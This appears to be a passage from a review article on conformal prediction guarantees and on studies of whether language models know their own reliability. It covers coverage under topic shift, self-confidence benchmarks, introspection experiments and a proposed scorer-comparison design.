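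Because the guarantee can stop holding without warning, Xie recommends monitoring a deployed system. The operator records a score for each interaction, such as whether the prediction set contained the right answer, and raises an alarm when a running statistic crosses a limit. After an alarm, the operator may have to suspend the old guarantee and recalibrate.

Detecting a small drop takes a fair amount of labelled data. With 50 labelled new questions, the fall from 90% to 82% is less than two standard deviations, so it could easily be chance. With 200, it is almost four. A detected drop shows that the scores of right answers have changed relative to the threshold, but not whether the scores still separate right answers from wrong ones.

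### Would self-knowledge travel better than a threshold?

A fixed threshold can fail on new kinds of questions even if the model has perfect self-knowledge, because the threshold was set using the calibration questions. The self-knowledge itself might hold up better, since a model that has it should recognise its uncertainty on new questions too.

Suppose a model's probabilities exactly match how often each option is right. On easy questions, it gives the right answer a probability of 1. On hard ones, it gives the four options 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the threshold for 90% coverage admits options with a probability of at least 0.25. The sets then cover 100% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, as in the 82% example. The table compares this model with a random number generator.

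| Scorer | Coverage, 50% hard | Coverage, 90% hard | Average set size, 50% hard | Average set size, 90% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 90% | 82% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Random numbers | 90% | 90% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The random scores keep their coverage when the topic changes because they don't depend on the questions. The model with perfect self-knowledge loses coverage because its scores vary with difficulty.

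A coverage failure under shift therefore shows that the calibration data no longer match the new questions. Coverage alone, whether it fails or holds, isn't evidence of whether the model has self-knowledge. Testing whether the scores still separate correct answers from wrong ones requires labeling new questions and measuring AUROC on them.

In this example, the model's probabilities still reflect its self-knowledge after the shift. Adding up the probabilities in each set gives 100% for easy questions and 80% for hard ones. Averaging these over the new mix of questions gives the correct 82%, without any new labels. This assumes that the probabilities stay accurate on unfamiliar questions, which is doubtful for a real model.

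In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score based partly on a model's internal activity works better on new subjects. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its final output step can also turn an earlier layer's activity into word probabilities. At each layer, the researchers measured how much more probable a sampled answer became when the prompt included the question. They added up these gains across layers and rescaled the totals for each question, so that the best sample got about 1 and the worst got 0. Each answer's final score, where higher is better, gives equal weight to the average of these figures and the answer's share of the samples.

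The researchers calibrated on one MMLU-Pro subject and tested on another, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 50 samples per question. They set a separate threshold for each score on the calibration subject and kept it unchanged for the test subject. Averaged over the models, coverage rose from 85.6% with a rival method, SConU-Pro, to 88.1% with the new score, while the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. A stricter threshold alone would have made the sets smaller but reduced coverage, so the new score must have ranked answers better on the unfamiliar subjects.

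This is limited evidence that information about answers can remain useful when the subject changes. The target error level is missing from the table of results across subjects, so readers can't tell from it whether either method met its target. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the guarantee still holds after the shift. Half of the score is answer frequency, which can be measured without access to the model's internal activity. The other half uses the internal signal, but the rescaling removes any sign that this signal was weak for a whole question. That half therefore mainly helps to choose between answers, not to recognise questions the model can't answer.

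*Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and colleagues that models' internal signals of truthfulness generalise poorly from one dataset to another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that, in the words of its subtitle, "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance". One of its methods is to train a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones from the language model's internal activity at the last word.

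Such a classifier learns from labelled statements, much as a conformal threshold depends on labelled questions. *Not One Belief* warns that a classifier can learn the task instead of revealing what the model's activity represents. If the classifier fails on a new dataset, the model's activity may no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, or the classifier may have learned a pattern that worked only on the old dataset. Wang and colleagues' score avoids this problem because its internal part is a fixed formula that isn't trained on labelled answers.

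## What would show that the model itself knows its reliability?

The best sign that a model knows its own reliability would be that it predicts its own mistakes better than an outsider can, without an answer key. Researchers can test this directly, without a conformal guarantee. So far, models' statements about what they can answer mostly reflect which questions are hard for language models in general. There is some evidence of model-specific information in models' internal activity and in models trained to judge themselves.

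Kadavath and colleagues reported an early positive result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They studied P(True), the probability a model gives that its answer is true, and P(IK), a prediction of whether the model knows the answer. Moran and Whiting cite the study as evidence that large models are reasonably well calibrated on average, but good calibration doesn't show that the information behind these estimates is specific to the model.

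### Does the more confident model do better?

Moran and Whiting tested for model-specific information in 20 models from seven developers, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering general knowledge (SQuAD, without its reference passages), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), law (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). Each model said yes or no to whether it could answer a question, and separately tried to answer it.

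Moran and Whiting first checked whether the models agreed about which questions they could answer. Suppose one model answers yes to the 80 easiest of 100 questions and another to the 40 easiest. The two rank the questions identically, but the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41 because one answers yes more readily. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes each model has a hidden level of confidence and answers yes when that level passes a threshold. By this measure, the two models agree almost perfectly.

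On SQuAD, a single shared factor explained about 55% of the variation in the models' confidence. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in their thresholds. The pattern was weaker on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, the method's assumptions did not hold, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the study of authors' ages, similarly found that stated confidence was a much better guide to which model was answering than to whether the answer was right.

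Agreement about difficulty isn't a fault if the same questions are hard for every model. The more important test is whether Claude, for example, does better than Gemini on questions where Claude answers yes and Gemini answers no. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting compared the differences in confidence with the differences in performance using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if there is no relationship. The average tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH.

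Even a high tau wouldn't prove that a model had information about which particular questions it was unusually good or bad at. Suppose each of the two models above correctly answers exactly the questions it predicted it would. On the 40 questions where their predictions differ, the model that predicted success is always the one that answers correctly, so tau is 1. Yet each model could make these predictions using only the shared ranking of questions and a threshold that matches its overall ability. When Moran and Whiting looked only at pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

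The MATH result came almost entirely from pairs in which one model had been trained to reason step by step and the other hadn't. The median tau for these pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models were of the same kind showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it and based their answer on that attempt. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, because their definition excludes attempting the task.

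A model that tries a problem and detects that it is stuck gets useful information without an answer key. But if attempting the problem gave each reasoning model information about its own particular weaknesses, we would expect some relationship between pairs of reasoning models, and none was found.

### How much the yes-or-no test can rule out

The study is a preprint. Its main test used one yes-or-no judgement per question at temperature zero, so a yes could mean anything from a slight preference to near certainty. If two models answer yes to most questions, they will disagree on few of them, and the test can miss information that a finer scale would show.

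Moran and Whiting also report that the shared confidence factor predicted performance much less well on questions that divided the models. On SQuAD, the correlation fell from 0.59 for all questions to 0.23 for the divisive ones. Part of that fall is expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which usually weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged.

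They repeated the confidence question 20 times for one or two representative models per benchmark to get a finer measure, and used the share of yes answers as the score. They compared this score with the average judgement of all the models, and with a simple classifier that used only features of the question's text, such as its length and whether it began with "how" or "why". The table shows the AUROC for each method, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

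| Benchmark and answering model | Own confidence | Average of all models | Question-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
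| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The average of all models did at least about as well as the model's own confidence in every row. We would expect this if confidence mostly reflects general difficulty. But averaging many judgements also cancels out random errors, so the average could predict better even if each model had some private information. A better test would check whether adding the model's own confidence to the average improves the prediction.

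The model's own confidence clearly beat the question-only classifier in four of the seven rows, so it contained information that these simple features of the text did not. But the classifier was deliberately crude, and one that used the meaning of the questions would be harder to beat.

### Can another model predict the mistakes as well?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each model would answer correctly. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both Llama's results and its own. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it was probably better at spotting wrong answers.

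The researchers then hid the answers, so that a model's ability to answer a question correctly no longer helped it judge another model's answer. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers conclude that models have little or no special information about whether their own answers are correct.

Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always expected Llama to succeed would also be about 78% accurate. The two accuracy figures therefore don't show that either predictor can identify the questions Llama would get wrong, and the tie between them is weak evidence about private information. AUROC would be a better basis for the comparison.

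Ashuach and colleagues did use AUROC and found some private information. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Over all questions, the other model's activity was usually just as useful. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the answering model's own activity gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. The model's own activity had no advantage on mathematics.

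The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense if the private information is about memory. A question can be equally obscure for two models even though only one of them has retained the fact. The advantage also grew in the later layers, which fits gradual retrieval from memory.

The test puts the outside classifier at a disadvantage. On questions where exactly one model is right, any sign that the other model will succeed points to the wrong conclusion about the answering model. But this is a problem only if the other model's activity contains private information about its own success. So the advantage, though its size is hard to interpret, suggests that at least some of these models have such information. It doesn't show that they can use it.

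### Training models to judge themselves

Even if models don't normally use such information, they may be able to learn to. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) made many slightly altered copies of a model. They gave each copy trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked it whether it knew the answer. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matched whether its answer was right. The researchers then moved the model's parameters towards those of the best-scoring copies and repeated the process.

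One paper measured discrimination by comparing how often a model answers yes on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong. The paper's figures imply that before training, Qwen2.5-3B answered yes on 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these rose to 71% and 31%. On d′, a standardised measure of this gap, the model went from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95 and GPT-5.2 at 0.94.

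The larger models show why such a measure is necessary. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no judgements matched its performance on 90.7% of questions, the highest share of any model in the comparison, but its d′ was only 0.68. It got 92.7% of the questions right, so answering yes every time would have matched its performance more often.

Differences in how hard questions are for language models generally could explain much of the improvement on real trivia. Park and colleagues therefore taught models fictional facts and then trained their self-judgement on real trivia. This training also made the models better at judging which fictional facts they knew. Knowing what language models usually know is no help with invented facts, so the improvement is some evidence of model-specific information. A direct comparison with another model's judgements would be stronger evidence.

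Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained six open models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. The labels came from five attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded choices that matched them. Prompting alone worked poorly. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, training raised the macro F1 of its choices from 0.51 to 0.80. Macro F1 gives equal weight to the problems a model should solve and those it should hand over.

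To check whether the models had merely learned which problems were hard, the researchers tested them on 722 programming problems, a type not used in training. They measured how often each Qwen model and an unrelated model, OLMoE-1B-7B, solved each problem in 32 attempts. The Qwen models' choices correlated with their own success rates even after accounting for OLMoE's, with partial correlations between 0.22 and 0.32. The choices' partial correlations with OLMoE's success rates, after accounting for the Qwen models' own, were between 0.04 and 0.09. The choices also scored about 0.05 or 0.06 higher on macro F1 than a rule that handed over the same number of problems, picking those OLMoE solved least often.

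This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but one small model's success rate is a rough measure of general difficulty. If OLMoE fails almost every time on both moderately hard and very hard problems, its success rate will be nearly the same for both. A Qwen model could then seem to know something about itself when it was only recognising which problems are harder for most stronger models. Comparing the Qwen model with several others of similar ability would test this.

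The judgements don't seem to depend on solving the problems first. The models normally wrote a short explanation before choosing, but they performed about as well when they chose first. In this respect, the result differs from the MATH exception in Moran and Whiting's study.

### Reporting an internal state

Some researchers have tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity that an outsider couldn't learn about from the prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activity that Claude models produced for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to their activity in an unrelated conversation. He then asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

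Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass this test by noticing something unusual without knowing that the change was internal. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept, but didn't alter its activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B still often reported an injected thought. Even when they could answer that the prompt was responsible, the models couldn't reliably distinguish this condition from a real injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's models in the same way, and they conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it.

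Neither study is about the reliability of answers. A model might detect an implanted thought about aquariums and still be unable to tell whether the birth date it just gave is right. The table compares these studies with the three requirements for self-knowledge.

| Study | Separates right answers from wrong ones? | Specific to the model? | Usable by the model without outside labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
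| Moran and Whiting | Weakly | No, except when models solved problems on the spot | Yes, as plain statements |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes, when predictors saw the answers | No advantage found | Yes, after training on labels |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Yes | Yes for facts, no for mathematics | Not shown |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, after training | Some indirect evidence from fictional facts | Yes, after training on labels |
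| Yang and colleagues | Yes, after training | Yes, compared with one other model | Yes, after training on labels |
| Lindsey | Not tested | Yes, for some internal states | Yes, but unreliably |
| Singh and colleagues | Not tested | Not established | Not established |

Moran and Whiting's negative result is compatible with the positive results after training, because it concerns ordinary models answering a plain question, while the positive results show what models can learn to do. Studies cited in Liu and colleagues' survey also disagree. Some find behaviour resembling metacognition, and others conclude that models are still far from giving effective confidence judgements.

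### Changing only the scorer

These tests suggest a way to make conformal results informative about self-knowledge. The researcher keeps the questions, the candidate answers, the calibration set and the error level the same, and changes only the scorer. Four scorers would be enough for a basic comparison:

- the answering model's own confidence
- another model's confidence in the same answers
- a classifier that reads only the question
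- random numbers.

Each scorer gets its own threshold from the same labelled questions. All four should then meet the same guarantee, since coverage doesn't depend on the quality of the scores. The evidence is in the size of the answer sets, the number of claims kept or the number of questions the model can answer.

No conformal study seems to have run this full comparison, so the design is inferred from the direct tests. For instance, none of the scorers that Mohri and Hashimoto compared was based on another model.

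Abstention is the simplest case because each question has only one answer to score. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions, and the user wants at most 10% of the answers it gives to be wrong. Half the questions are about familiar subjects, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about obscure ones, where it is right 30% of the time. The model also recognises some of the obscure facts it has retained. Questions about these facts make up 10% of all questions, and the model is right on 90% of them.

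With large calibration and test sets, the results would be as follows.

| Scorer | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | almost none |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 50% |
| Another model that recognises only familiar subjects | 50% |
| The model's own confidence | 60% |
| A stronger model that knows all the right answers | 67% |

The gap between random numbers and the model's own confidence shows that the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The classifier accounts for most of that gap, because it can answer all the questions about familiar subjects. The remaining 10 percentage points come from information that isn't in the question alone. The other model in the third row can't provide it either, which is evidence that the information is specific to the answering model. If the model's own confidence had also allowed only 50%, the guarantee would have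 been just as valid, but there would be no sign that the model knows more about its reliability than how difficult questions are in general.

A classifier that sees only the question gives every candidate answer the same score, so its answer set would include either all four options or none. The researcher can fix this by keeping the answering model's ranking of the options and letting each scorer decide only how far down the ranking to go. The outside classifier in the earlier example gave Model A the same sets as Model B in this way. In claim filtering, a question-only classifier would similarly keep or delete whole responses, unless it was combined with a fixed ranking of the claims.

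Xiao and colleagues came close to this comparison, though without a conformal guarantee. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama3-70B, on the past results of eight models and used it to decide which of Llama3-70B's answers to accept. With a 5% limit on errors, they could accept 30% more answers this way than by using Llama3-70B's own confidence, and 10.8% more than by using a version trained on the results of a single model.

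The result shows that an outsider can be the more useful scorer, but the comparison was uneven because the outsider was trained on tens of thousands of labelled results and Llama3-70B's confidence was not. The version of the outsider trained on eight models also had more data than the version trained on one. A fair test of specificity would give every scorer the same amount of training, or none.

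### When another model is the better judge

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the design. A stronger model lets the user answer 67% of questions, more than the answering model's own confidence does, because it can produce the right answers and check the answering model's against them. The answering model still has private information in this example. The comparison therefore can't rule out self-knowledge when a model loses to an outside judge, or establish it when the judge it beats is weak.

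One response is to hide the answers from all the scorers, as Xiao and colleagues did. In the example, the stronger model would then have only the question and would fall back to 50%. The answering model would stay at 60% if it could recognise the facts it had retained before it answered. But if its information appeared only while it was writing the answer, hiding the answer would remove the signal the researcher was looking for.

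A second response is to have two models judge both their own answers and each other's. Suppose using Model Q's confidence lets us answer 4 percentage points more of the questions than using Model P's when both judge P's answers, and 16 points more when both judge Q's. If Q were just a better judge, its lead should be about the same in both cases. The extra 12 points suggest that at least one of the models knows something specific about its own answers. The two models should have similar accuracy, because answer rates also depend on how often a model is right.

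Models may also judge their own answers badly for reasons unrelated to what they know. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were generally more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's but as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

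A uniform increase in confidence wouldn't change conformal results, but a large increase for some wrong answers can move them above right ones in the ranking. A useful fifth scorer would therefore be the answering model's confidence when the answer is presented as someone else's. If it did better than ordinary self-assessment, the model would have had useful information that the usual prompt didn't elicit.

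### When the score adds knowledge of its own

The other objection applies to scores that researchers fit to a model's internal activity. A classifier trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong might learn from those marks that the model usually gets questions about medieval abbots wrong. Since the model's activity reflects the subject of the question, the classifier can use it to recognise these questions and predict a wrong answer. It would do well even if the activity contained no sign of whether the model knew the answer.

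Moran and Whiting give an example that uses text instead of internal activity. On LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.47. A classifier that used the question and the model's written reasoning about its confidence, counting words such as "maybe" and "wait", reached 0.79. A classifier that saw only the question reached 0.66, so more than half of the improvement could have come from the labels and the question rather than from information that the model wrote down but didn't use.

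The remedy is to train the same kind of classifier, with the same labels, on other inputs. One version should use another model's activity, as in Ashuach and colleagues' study. Another should use only the first layer's representation of the words, before the model has processed them together. Singh and colleagues used this second control to test an earlier claim of introspection, in which models seemed able to predict categories derived from their own internal activity. Classifiers given only the first-layer representation did at least as well as the models, so the task didn't require access to later activity.

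If a classifier that reads the answering model's later activity still beats both versions, its advantage probably comes from the model's own processing. A fixed formula, like the one Wang and colleagues use, needs these controls less.

Neither kind of score shows that the model itself can use the information. Showing that requires a score the model produces itself, such as a stated probability or a choice to hand over the question. The models trained by Park and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues could supply such scores. A comparison would test all three requirements at once if it checked whether these scores allow more answers at the same error level than scores from equally trained outside scorers.
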